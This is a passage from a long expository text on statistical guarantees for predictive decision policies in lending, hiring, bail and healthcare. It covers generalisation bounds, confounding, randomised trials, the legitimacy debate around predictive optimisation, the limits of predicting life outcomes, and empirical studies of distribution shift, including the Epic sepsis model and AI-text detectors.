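Suppose the employment agency used to allocate training by lottery, with a 50% chance for 1,000 high-risk people and a 20% chance for 1,000 moderate-risk people. It now considers training only the moderate-risk group. Among high-risk people, 500 went without training and 400 of them stayed unemployed, which becomes 800 when each person counts double. Among moderate-risk people, 200 had training and 60 of them stayed unemployed, which becomes 300 when each person counts five times. The estimate is 1,100 out of 2,000, or 55%, which matches the table. An unweighted average over the same 700 records would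 have given 66%.

The proof of the classical bound also works here. If every probability is at least κ, each weighted outcome lies between 0 and 1/κ, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a gap 1/κ times as large. With 10,000 people, 1,000 candidate policies and κ = 0.2, every estimate is within about 11.5 points of the truth with 95% confidence. The policy with the best estimate is then at most 23 points worse than the best of the thousand. With a million people, the difference would be at most 2.3 points.

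In 2018 the economists Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proved a bound of this kind for infinite classes of policies. Their bound on the expected shortfall, which they call regret, is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the VC dimension of the class, and grows as κ gets smaller. Susan Athey and Stefan Wager obtained the same rate in 2021 for records in which the analyst must estimate the probabilities. Their method combines the estimated probabilities with predicted outcomes so that the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors. If each is off by a tenth, the bias is on the order of a hundredth.

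These theorems provide a guarantee of the same form as the one for prediction, but for a policy's effect on outcomes, which is the right quantity under this view. They also require assumptions that the classical bound did not need.

### Overlap, hidden causes and interference

The first assumption is overlap, meaning that every kind of person had some chance of each decision. A lender that charges a higher rate to everyone with a missed payment violates this assumption. If 20% of those borrowers default, the lender's records cannot show how many would have defaulted at the ordinary rate. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that the effect of a prediction cannot in general be recovered from data collected under a fixed, deterministic model. Adding some randomness to the predictions solves the problem, provided the lender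 records those predictions.

They show that a few other features of the model can also help in estimating how the rate affects defaults. If the model sorts people into a handful of rate bands while their underlying risk varies smoothly, people just on either side of a boundary have nearly the same file but pay different rates. A jump in defaults at the boundary therefore reveals the effect of the rate, but only for people near it.

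No hidden confounding means that, among people with the same file, nothing unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose half of the job seekers with a certain file are highly motivated, and that 40% of them and 60% of the rest stay unemployed whether or not they are trained. If caseworkers sense motivation and train only the motivated half, the records show 40% unemployment after training and 60% without it. The inverse-propensity estimate is then that training lowers unemployment by 20 percentage points, although it has no effect. Adding a million more records would not correct the error. Analysts can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result, but they can't tell from the records whether one exists.

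Finally, one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. If a town has a fixed number of vacancies, 100 trained people may take 20 jobs that others would have had. A comparison of trained and untrained people will show a large benefit, while unemployment in the town stays the same.

### Randomised trials

Supporters of this view rank trials above any analysis of old records because random assignment ensures overlap and rules out hidden confounding by design. A trial can also randomise access to the model instead of the treatment itself, so that its result reflects how staff respond to the predictions, even if they ignore them. In Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, researchers randomised whether a judge saw a risk score in each case.

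A trial that assigns scores case by case can understate their effect, because a judge who learns something from the scores may apply it to cases without one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend assigning whole caregivers, some with access to the model and some without. This takes many more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. To detect a fall in the death rate from 10% to 8% with 80% power, a trial needs about 6,400 patients if it assigns them individually. It needs about 19,000 if it assigns doctors who each have 100 patients, and the outcomes of each doctor's patients have a correlation of 0.02.

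### New places, later years and full scale

A trial measures an effect on certain people, at certain sites, in certain years. An institution that relies on the result elsewhere faces distribution shift again. Suppose training lowers long-term unemployment by 2 points among high-risk people and 20 points among moderate-risk people. Training everyone would lower it by 11 points in a town with equal numbers of each, but by only 3.8 points in a town where 90% are high-risk. Planners can predict this difference if they know the effect in each group and the effects stay the same. In a recession with no vacancies, however, the effect might vanish in both groups.

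Worst-case guarantees are weaker for effects than for error rates. A decision can help a person, harm them or do neither, so the average benefit can change by up to twice the total variation distance between two populations. A 2-point benefit in a trial therefore guarantees some benefit only in populations less than 1 point from the trial population by that measure. The shifts in the earlier scorecard example were 5 to 10 points, too large for this guarantee to apply.

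Trials are also slow. The Dane County trial assigned cases for 30 months and followed defendants for two years. In that time, a company that retrains its model every year would have replaced it four times. Staff may also pay more attention to a tool while researchers are watching. An effect can also disappear when a program expands. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a digital health service that did well in a pilot but proved ineffective in a larger trial. It had few staff, so each additional patient delayed help for the others.

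Supporters can answer much of this with better trials. If an agency randomises whole towns instead of individuals, the measured effect includes competition for jobs within a town. A staged roll-out, in which chance decides who starts first, accounts for changes over time. Suppose ten of twenty hospitals start using an alarm in January and the others wait until July. A bad flu season raises the death rate from 10% of patients to 12% at the waiting hospitals and to 11% at those with the alarm. A comparison with the previous year would suggest that the alarm increased deaths, but the comparison between hospitals shows that it prevented one death per 100 patients.

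Randomising within each of many sites gives a separate estimate for each one, which gives some idea of how the effect varies. If a new hospital is exchangeable with twenty trial hospitals, in the sense used for conformal prediction, the chance that a similar trial there would give a worse result than all twenty is 1 in 21. This guarantee applies to a hospital outside the trial, and it is stronger than any number of patients at a single site could provide. But it treats hospitals as draws from one source, as the classical bound treats borrowers, and it relies on twenty cases instead of 10,000. The assumption of a single source may not hold, because hospitals that volunteer for trials probably have better staff and records than those that adopt the tool later.

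A hospital that doubts the comparison can keep testing the alarm on its own patients. If it treats 10,000 patients a year and withholds the alarm from a random 500, its yearly estimate of the effect on deaths has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. If the alarm cuts the death rate from 10% to 8%, about ten of those 500 patients would die each year because they didn't have it, and one year's results would often be too uncertain to show that it works.

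## The view that such policies are illegitimate unless proved otherwise

Many institutions sort people by their predicted futures without the trial evidence that a hospital might have for its alarm. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that such policies should not be presumed legitimate. They define "predictive optimisation" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. A college does this if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not if it applies a handwritten rule about test scores or trains a model to imitate its admissions officers.

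Wang and colleagues argue that all predictive optimisation systems share flaws that redesign cannot easily remove. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it, whereas at present campaigners have to prove harm one system at a time. Without adopting a full theory of legitimacy, they require at least that a system do what its developer promises, which is usually to be accurate, fair and efficient. They accordingly write in the abstract of the 2024 journal version that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms".

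To test the thesis, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, including news stories, papers from a machine learning conference, and prize contests for data scientists. They found 47 possible applications and chose eight that had serious consequences, wide use and enough public documentation. The table is based on their summary.

| System | What matters | What the model predicts | Decision |
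|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest or missing court | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | A measure of success at the firm | Whether to hire or interview |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college | Varies, e.g. enrolment until next autumn | Which students get help |
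| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loan and interest rate |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone was assessed as high-risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical need | Healthcare costs | Place in a care programme |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Policy and price |

### Seven objections

Wang and colleagues raise seven objections, and several involve problems that invalidate a generalisation bound, with examples from real systems. One of these problems is distribution shift. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for bail decisions, using 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

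Another objection is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. The paper points to the gap between risk and benefit, and cites evidence that higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. People also adapt to the rule. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most can guess the safer answer. A proposal to allocate donor kidneys by predicted years of life gained was rejected partly because it would have given patients a reason to neglect their own kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant.

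The fourth objection is that many outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but an outside study found 0.63. A linear model with two features predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 features. A bound on accuracy that held for the people a system judges would answer the objection about shift, and with a correct model of how people respond, it could also cover gaming and altered outcomes. It would not answer the fourth objection, because certifying that a system's accuracy is low does not raise it.

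The other three objections would stand even if the lender had a perfect guarantee. One is that a model may predict the wrong thing. Optum's model predicted healthcare costs, and it underestimated Black patients' needs because they often receive less care than equally sick white patients. A tighter bound on the error in predicting costs would not have helped them.

Error rates can also differ between groups even when every forecast is calibrated. Suppose a score puts each borrower's chance of default at either 10% or 60%, and both figures are accurate in each of two groups. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second default, then 60% of the first group and 20% of the second must have the high score. A lender that refuses everyone with the high score will refuse 40% of the people who would have repaid in the first group, but only 10% in the second. When default rates differ, no calibrated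 score can in general avoid such gaps unless it predicts perfectly.

The last objection is that people cannot effectively contest the decisions. In the Netherlands, an automated system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of errors in their data that they could not correct, and the government eventually resigned. An institution can offer explanations and human review, but the staff time this takes reduces the savings that developers promise.

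Wang and colleagues conclude that all seven objections apply to all eight systems, but they rate their evidence as partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations, including all seven for Velogica. Their evidence that Velogica's accuracy is limited is that the company has published no accuracy figures, which does not show that its predictions are poor. The review is therefore better evidence that developers have not shown their systems to work than that the systems fail. The argument about the burden of proof needs only the first of these claims, but extending it to all predictive optimisation assumes that these eight systems resemble the rest.

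### What counts as a reason

Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, two of the paper's authors, develop the complaint about missing reasons in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, written with Moritz Hardt. Its chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* compares learned policies with bureaucracies rather than with individual officials. Banks and colleges rarely let one person decide freely. They have written rules, stated reasons and appeals because officials can be biased and nobody can inspect their thinking. The fact that human minds are also opaque therefore doesn't excuse a model that gives no reasons.

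The chapter takes two meanings of "arbitrary" from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because the institution treats like cases differently, perhaps depending on which official is on duty. It can also be arbitrary because the rule has no good basis, even if the institution applies it consistently. The chapter's example is a coach who picks a running team by the colour of people's shoes.

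A fixed scorecard prevents inconsistency, but some ways of adapting to changing populations reintroduce it. A lender that refits its scorecard in March may refuse someone it would have accepted in February, and one that uses a random mixture of models can treat identical applicants differently on the same day.

A model learned from data uses a feature only insofar as it predicts the outcome, but a rule based on that feature can still seem groundless. Suppose a town's only shoe shop sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. Shoe colour then predicts speed reliably, and a bound on the error of a coach who relies on it would hold for new runners from the same town. A fast runner with small feet could still object that the colour of her shoes has nothing to do with how she runs.

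Some people conclude that institutions should use only features that cause the outcome. Even this may not make a policy legitimate, because a cause may be outside a person's control. Many American states limit how far car insurers can count events such as the death of a spouse against a customer, although such a death may lead to financial hardship and so make a claim more likely. These laws make predictions somewhat less accurate so that people do not pay more for misfortunes they could not prevent.

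### Statistical evidence about one person

Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, says the usual objections to algorithms in legal settings are that they are biased, secret and hard to interpret. Even if developers fixed all three problems, an older puzzle about evidence would remain. Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attack and kill a guard, and nobody knows which one took no part. Any given prisoner has a 99% chance of being guilty, yet most scholars think a court should not convict him on that figure alone. They would accept the testimony of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time, even though guilt is then less likely.

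Philosophers have offered several explanations. One is that if a witness falsely says a prisoner attacked the guard, something must have gone wrong, such as a mistake or a lie, but if a prisoner is innocent despite the 99% figure, there is nothing to explain, because one of them had to be. Another is that the witness would probably have testified differently if the prisoner were innocent, while the figure would be the same.

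Holm extends the argument to loans and other benefits. Suppose a lender should approve exactly those applicants who will repay. Approving or refusing an applicant then expresses a judgement about her, so the lender needs a justified belief about whether she will repay. A score shows only that, say, nine in ten people with files like hers repay. If purely statistical evidence cannot justify a belief about one person, the lender should not decide on the score alone.

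The main objection comes from Enoch and co-authors, who ask whether you would want for your children a court system that convicts only on the right kind of evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second. Holm replies that legitimacy depends on more than accuracy, but he accepts that other values can outweigh his argument. He doubts, for instance, that a country with too few eye specialists should give up automated screening for diabetic eye disease. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, also dispute how widely Holm's argument applies, because they think some probabilities computed by software are more than bare statistics.

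Holm's argument seems strongest for accusations about the past, such as welfare fraud, where an investigator could look for evidence about the particular parent. It is weaker for lending, because the default being predicted has not happened yet. Even a loan officer who interviews the applicant must rely on what people like her usually do. A lender that charges her more for a higher risk need not believe that she will default. It is making a bet, and she can reasonably object to the terms without showing that the lender has misjudged her.

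### How predictable lives are

Some of these objections would matter less if models could predict individual lives accurately. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used a survey that followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000 and oversampled births to unmarried mothers. Teams used data from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams took part. The organisers judged the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

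The measure was R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's average squared error to the average squared error from predicting the mean for everyone. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the mean. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best R² for grades was 0.19, from data with 12,942 features and 2,121 training cases, and that predictability was also low for the other five outcomes. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error is only 10% smaller than from predicting the mean, because the square root of 0.81 is 0.9. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the typical error falls from 0.70 to 0.63.

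Simple accuracy would have made some of these predictions look much better. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. A model that always predicts "no eviction" would therefore be right about 94% of the time but useless for finding families in trouble.

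Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* that, even with thousands of features, the best entries also did only modestly better than a linear model with four variables chosen by an expert.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a prediction f(X) into two parts:

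E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The first part, irreducible error, is how much outcomes vary among people with identical recorded features X. The second, learning error, is how far the model's predictions are from the true average outcomes for such people. More training cases can reduce the learning error, and a generalisation bound can limit how far a model falls short of the best in its class. Only a change in the task, such as recording different features, can reduce the irreducible error.

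To find out where the errors came from, the researchers interviewed 40 families, including many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best model predicted. A girl they call Bella had a stable childhood, but her father died after the last survey used for prediction. Her mother became depressed and Bella's grades fell. A boy who was predicted to average 3.15 averaged 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. Another girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when she was small, which no survey question recorded.

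These accounts make it plausible that much of the error was irreducible. But families can often find a cause for a surprising result afterwards, and the interviews don't show how much each kind of error contributed. The interviews also didn't reveal a few missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Adding many more questions might reduce irreducible error, but it would make learning harder unless many more families were added too. Even with yes-or-no answers, 12,942 features allow 2^12,942 different files, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

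### Newer data and models

Cantrell and colleagues tested whether the Challenge had picked unusually difficult outcomes. They used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, the best procedure typically did little better than an extremely simple benchmark. On the original outcomes, their models did about as well as the Challenge's best entries. The results are provisional because the team has so far used half of the families and will repeat the analysis on the rest after peer review. The team also used models from standard software libraries, so the study shows little about what the newest methods could do with larger datasets.

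Larger datasets exist. Cantrell and colleagues cite six studies from 2024 to 2026, including work by Germans Savcisens and colleagues with Danish national registers. They write that studies in this field typically find low predictability, though it varies with the outcome and the data. Registers cover far more people than the Challenge's survey, which should reduce learning error, but they cannot record events that have not happened yet, such as a death in the family.

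Large language models let researchers make predictions from new kinds of data. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) applied them to essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The result in its title suggests that how well educational outcomes can be predicted depends partly on what researchers record. The study covers only one generation, whose schooling may differ from that of today's pupils, and did not examine eviction or job loss. The evidence up to 2026 therefore gives some reason to expect better predictions of education, but not of individual lives in general.

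### Scarce places, human rules and the cost of refusal

Poor predictions can still be useful for allocating scarce places. Suppose 200 of 1,000 families will face a crisis next year, and a charity can support 100 families. A model picks 100 families, 50 of whom will face a crisis. Its R² is only about 0.06, but drawing names at random would reach only 20 such families on average. These figures don't measure whether the charity's support prevents crises.

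Now suppose 200 of 1,000 families are mistreating a child, and a child protection agency uses an equally accurate model to choose 100 families to investigate. It investigates 50 innocent families and misses 150 of the 200 cases. Wang and colleagues accept part of this distinction, since they demand stronger justification for imposing a burden than for offering an opportunity. They also demand more when the consequences are severe, the decision-maker is a government, or people have nowhere else to go. A travel agency that uses predictions to target holiday adverts needs much less justification.

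One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Decision makers who use one openly admit that nobody can predict well who will succeed, and they give all qualified people the same chance. In the charity example, a lottery among all 1,000 families would reach 30 fewer families in need, which is a large loss in exchange for equal chances. Another alternative is a public rule based on simple categories, such as the American rules that gave early Covid-19 vaccines to health workers and older people. People could understand and debate those rules, and see roughly when their turn would come.

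The decisions that models replace have many of the same flaws. Loan officers learn nothing about the applicants they refuse, judges see arrests instead of crimes, and applicants try to impress interviewers. Handwritten rules can miss their aims too. The textbook chapter cites a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that American housing authorities often put veterans ahead of households with especially high rents, although helping such households seemed closer to the programme's basic purpose. To build a model, officials would have had to state what they wanted to predict. This reply weakens the case for presuming that only models are illegitimate, but it does not justify a model that is no better than a flawed rule and harder to challenge.

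How one counts mistakes also matters. Wang and colleagues criticise a proposal by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors to postpone hip and knee replacements for patients who are likely to die within a year of surgery. By the proposal's own figures, passing over the riskiest tenth of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but delay 38,533 for people who would have survived the year. Nearly 80% of the refusals would be wrong. But the operations would go to other eligible patients who have a lower risk of dying and who now wait. A fair comparison has to include their benefit as well as the pain of those passed over.

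Refusing to use a model can also harm people. The New York bail study's pessimistic estimate is that a city that jails 10,000 defendants a year could jail 1,850 fewer by following the model, with no increase in crime. Wang and colleagues would answer that texting defendants reminders of their court dates, or using detention less, might help more. They also allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative causes serious harm.

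The proposed test is a list of 27 questions for developers to answer before deployment. Developers can answer some in advance, such as what the model predicts and how people can appeal, but they need to see the system in use to answer others, such as how judges and defendants will react. A regulator that demanded all the evidence first would block the trials that could supply it, so the presumption needs an exception for small, supervised experiments.

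## How large the shifts are in practice

An institution that tests its rule every year, or adds an allowance for a bounded shift, assumes that the next population will be fairly close to the last. Theory cannot show how close it will be, so the evidence comes from researchers who measure how much accuracy trained models lose on data from new sources.

### A remade test and a collection of hard cases

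ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave online workers the original labelling instructions. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. The accuracy of the model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

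Chance could explain only about one point of this drop. The results also didn't fit the explanation that models had adapted to the old test set because developers had consulted it so often. The newest models should then have lost the most, since their developers had the most chances to adapt them, but the more accurate models tended to lose slightly less. The ranking of models hardly changed, so the old test set had still identified the better ones, although it overstated their accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest images they had collected. This difference, which they had tried hard to avoid, therefore lowered accuracy by about eight times the 1.4 points that the bound for a single rule allows for sampling error.

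*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as new hospitals, new cameras and later years. In one, a model that classifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa. Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which performance dropped substantially, so WILDS shows that large losses occur but not how common they are. Their appendix describes other datasets without such a drop, including weapon possession across races and places, object recognition for self-driving cars across locations, and the sentiment of reviews over time.

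### Records about people

Banks, hospitals and public agencies mostly use tables of recorded facts rather than images. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from such tables. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others. The table shows how much accuracy a well-tuned standard model lost in eight of the tasks.

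| What the model predicts | How the test group differs | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
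| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

The median loss over all 15 tasks was 5.1 points. Seven of the losses exceeded the 5.6-point shift that the lender in the earlier example could tolerate. However, Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a measurable loss, and some of their splits are more severe than any shift expected in an ordinary year. For example, a lender seldom trains a model on one band of credit risk and then lends only to another. The losses on all three regional splits were below 3 points.

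In a comparison of 19 kinds of model, including several versions of the robust methods that minimise the worst loss in a ball of populations, none consistently beat the standard models. The robust methods narrowed the gap between familiar and new groups, but mainly by doing worse on the familiar groups.

As with ImageNet, models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be more accurate on new data, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and models. Part of that correlation may arise because some tasks are easier than others in both settings. Accuracy on familiar groups and the change in the outcome rate together accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy on new groups. This result has limited use for a lender, who learns the new default rate only after the loans have run their course.

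### Whether the people or the relation changed

A lender's loss can come partly from a new mix of applicants and partly from a new relation between files and outcomes. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates the two parts using files found in both populations. Its method builds a shared mix of those files, giving the most weight to files that are common in both, and then changes the mix and the relation one at a time.

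Suppose the share of applicants with a missed payment rises from 11% to 17%, and default among people with clean files rises from 4% to 10%. About 13% of the shared mix then has a missed payment, and the earlier scorecard's error changes in three steps.

| Mix of applicants | Relation between file and default | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 8.0% |
| Shared | Old | 8.9% |
| Shared | New | 14.2% |
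| New | New | 15.3% |

The middle step, worth 5.3 of the 7.3 points, is concept shift. The other two steps are covariate shift.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to natural shifts in real tabular data. In 169 pairs of source and target populations, a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. The paper's analysis attributes more than half of the loss to concept shift in 87% of these pairs, although its introduction gives the figure as 80%. The count covers only large losses, so it doesn't measure how often they happen. When the researchers moved a model from 2010 to 2017, however, most of the loss came from the changed mix of people rather than concept shift.

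In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), Zeng, Liu and colleagues analysed 7,650 pairs of places in three American census datasets and also found concept shift more prevalent than covariate shift. They write that covariate shift is more prevalent in images. A photograph usually contains everything needed to identify what it shows, whereas a table often omits something that affects the outcome. If the omitted fact varies between places, people with identical records will have different outcomes in different places.

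In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a model that predicted income lost 10.3 points when they moved it from California to Puerto Rico. After they added a feature about people's English, it lost 2.1. The apparent change in how the recorded features related to income came largely from a difference in English, which the records had left out. Concept shift therefore depends partly on what the records include, and an institution can sometimes reduce it by recording more. But separating the two kinds of shift requires outcomes from both places, and a lender entering a new market does not yet have outcomes there.

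These findings seem to conflict with TableShift, where losses followed the change in the outcome rate and had no clear relation to concept shift. Much of the conflict may come from how the studies divide up a shift. In the earlier example, label shift also changed the default rate for each kind of file, and the scorecard's error rose from 8% to 11%. Liu and colleagues' method would attribute 52% of that rise to concept shift. Gardner and colleagues also call their analysis of the types of shift exploratory. In both studies, changes in outcomes matter, and neither study supports assuming that only the mix of applicants changes.

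Guarantees are also weakest under concept shift, because reweighting old records cannot correct it and the bounds from domain adaptation put it in a term the lender cannot estimate. By the total variation inequality, the loss of 10.3 points implies that the joint distributions of recorded features and income in California and Puerto Rico were at least about 0.103 apart in total variation distance.

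A robust method may not protect the lender against such a shift. Liu and colleagues tested 60,000 configurations of methods on five tabular datasets, and the robust ones did no better than ordinary fitting. The type of model and its tuning mattered more than the shape or radius of the ball of distributions that a robust method guards against. The worst-case theorems still hold, but they are poor evidence that a robust method will predict better.

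### The sepsis alarm

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how hard it can be to tell a shift from a change in how a model is tested. The earlier figures from *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* come from a 2021 outside validation, in which the model missed 67% of septic patients and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Only 12% of the patients flagged in that validation had sepsis, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two emergency departments. So of every 1,000 patients in the 2021 validation, the model flagged 180, of whom about 22 had sepsis, and missed about 44 others who had it.

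The vendor had reported much better results. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests two possible causes besides a shift between the vendor's development hospitals and the hospital that ran the test. The model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability may have come from doctors who already suspected an infection. Some comparisons also used outcome labels that did not come from clinical criteria, and the same model can score differently on the same ward if two studies count different patients as septic.

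Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, and ran the first version silently on the same patients. Using one definition of sepsis throughout, they found that the AUC ranged between sites from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. These differences are better evidence of shift than the 2021 result because the sites were evaluated in the same way, but they do not isolate concept shift. The second version did best at a Cleveland hospital where the median visit lasted about five hours, and worst at the University of Michigan, where it lasted about 22 hours. Septic patients are easier to rank above the rest when many visits are short and by people who are not very ill, even if the same signs indicate sepsis everywhere.

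For a hospital, the alert threshold may matter more than the AUC. To catch 60% of cases, the threshold had to be 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or raise far more alerts. Even with a local threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The second version had also been tuned on each site's own past patients before launch, so its better results support local fitting but do not show how well a model would perform at a new site without retuning.

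In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted each stay once and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. The usual method gives each stay one score, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for a septic patient and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. It ignores false alarms earlier in a septic patient's stay, and patients without sepsis often go home before they have much chance to trigger one. Counting every prediction removes these advantages, but the result then depends on how far ahead the model has to predict.

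The gap of 0.24 between the two methods involves no shift, yet it is more than twice the spread of the second version's AUC across Wong and colleagues' four health systems. When Tuttle and colleagues also simulated the common practice of muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, reports that the share of patients with sepsis and the definition of a case strongly influence such scores. Although the 2021 validation is good evidence against trusting a vendor's figures, it is therefore weak evidence about how far populations differ.

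### Models trained on broad data

Training a model on broader data should reduce how often it encounters unfamiliar cases. This benefit is limited for tabular data about people, because no amount of other data records whether a particular region's borrowers will repay next year. Broad training could still help if the model learned how relations such as the one between borrowers' characteristics and repayment tend to change.

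*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) uses a foundation model for tables, which learns from many datasets and then makes predictions on a new one without further training. The model was trained to predict later cases from earlier ones on millions of artificial datasets in which the causes of the outcome changed over time. Given a lender's dated records, such a model could estimate how the relation between applicants' characteristics and repayment has been changing, and extend the trend. On 18 small datasets, its accuracy on later periods was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest rival. Eight of these datasets were artificial, and the method assumes that real changes resemble those in its training data. A steady decline in the value of a job title as a predictor might resemble them, but a sudden change in bankruptcy law probably would not.

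Another approach writes each row of a table as a sentence, has a large language model convert the sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and trains an ordinary classifier on the embeddings. Zeng and colleagues added written information about each place, hoping it would stand in for the missing variables. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict income in six American states and territories. Many of those trained on embeddings gave everyone the same answer, although the same settings had worked on the original tables.

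This failure can look like robustness. Suppose ten working models score around 80% at home and 70% elsewhere, with no relation between the two scores, and ten failed models all score 60% at home and 50% elsewhere. A straight line will fit the twenty models well, but it won't help choose among the ten that work. Mattioli and colleagues observed inflated correlations of this kind. This matters for methods that estimate accuracy without labels. One of the ten that Yu and colleagues tested relies on how often models agree with one another, and models that give everyone the same answer agree perfectly. Yu and colleagues' collection included models broadly pretrained on images, and most of the methods still failed on natural shifts.

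Detectors of machine-written text are a test case from language, the area where broad pretraining has helped most. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built each detector by further training RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on general text, on a single collection of human and machine writing. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones.

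| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE (ten mixed domains) | FAID (academic text) | MIRAGE (five mixed domains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

The detector trained on peer reviews was nearly perfect on other peer reviews but almost useless on MAGE. The detector trained on MIRAGE did better on peer reviews than on other MIRAGE text, but the detector trained on peer reviews failed on MIRAGE. Distances such as total variation cannot predict this difference because they are the same in both directions.

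Shen and colleagues found that, under such shifts, a detector could confidently label most human writing from an unfamiliar domain as machine-written. A university that relied on the detector's score on familiar kinds of text might therefore accuse honest students. Combining several training collections helped but left a large performance gap, while a little data from the new source helped a great deal. On one set of unfamiliar academic texts, which the detector had to classify as human, machine or mixed, further training on a small sample raised accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%.

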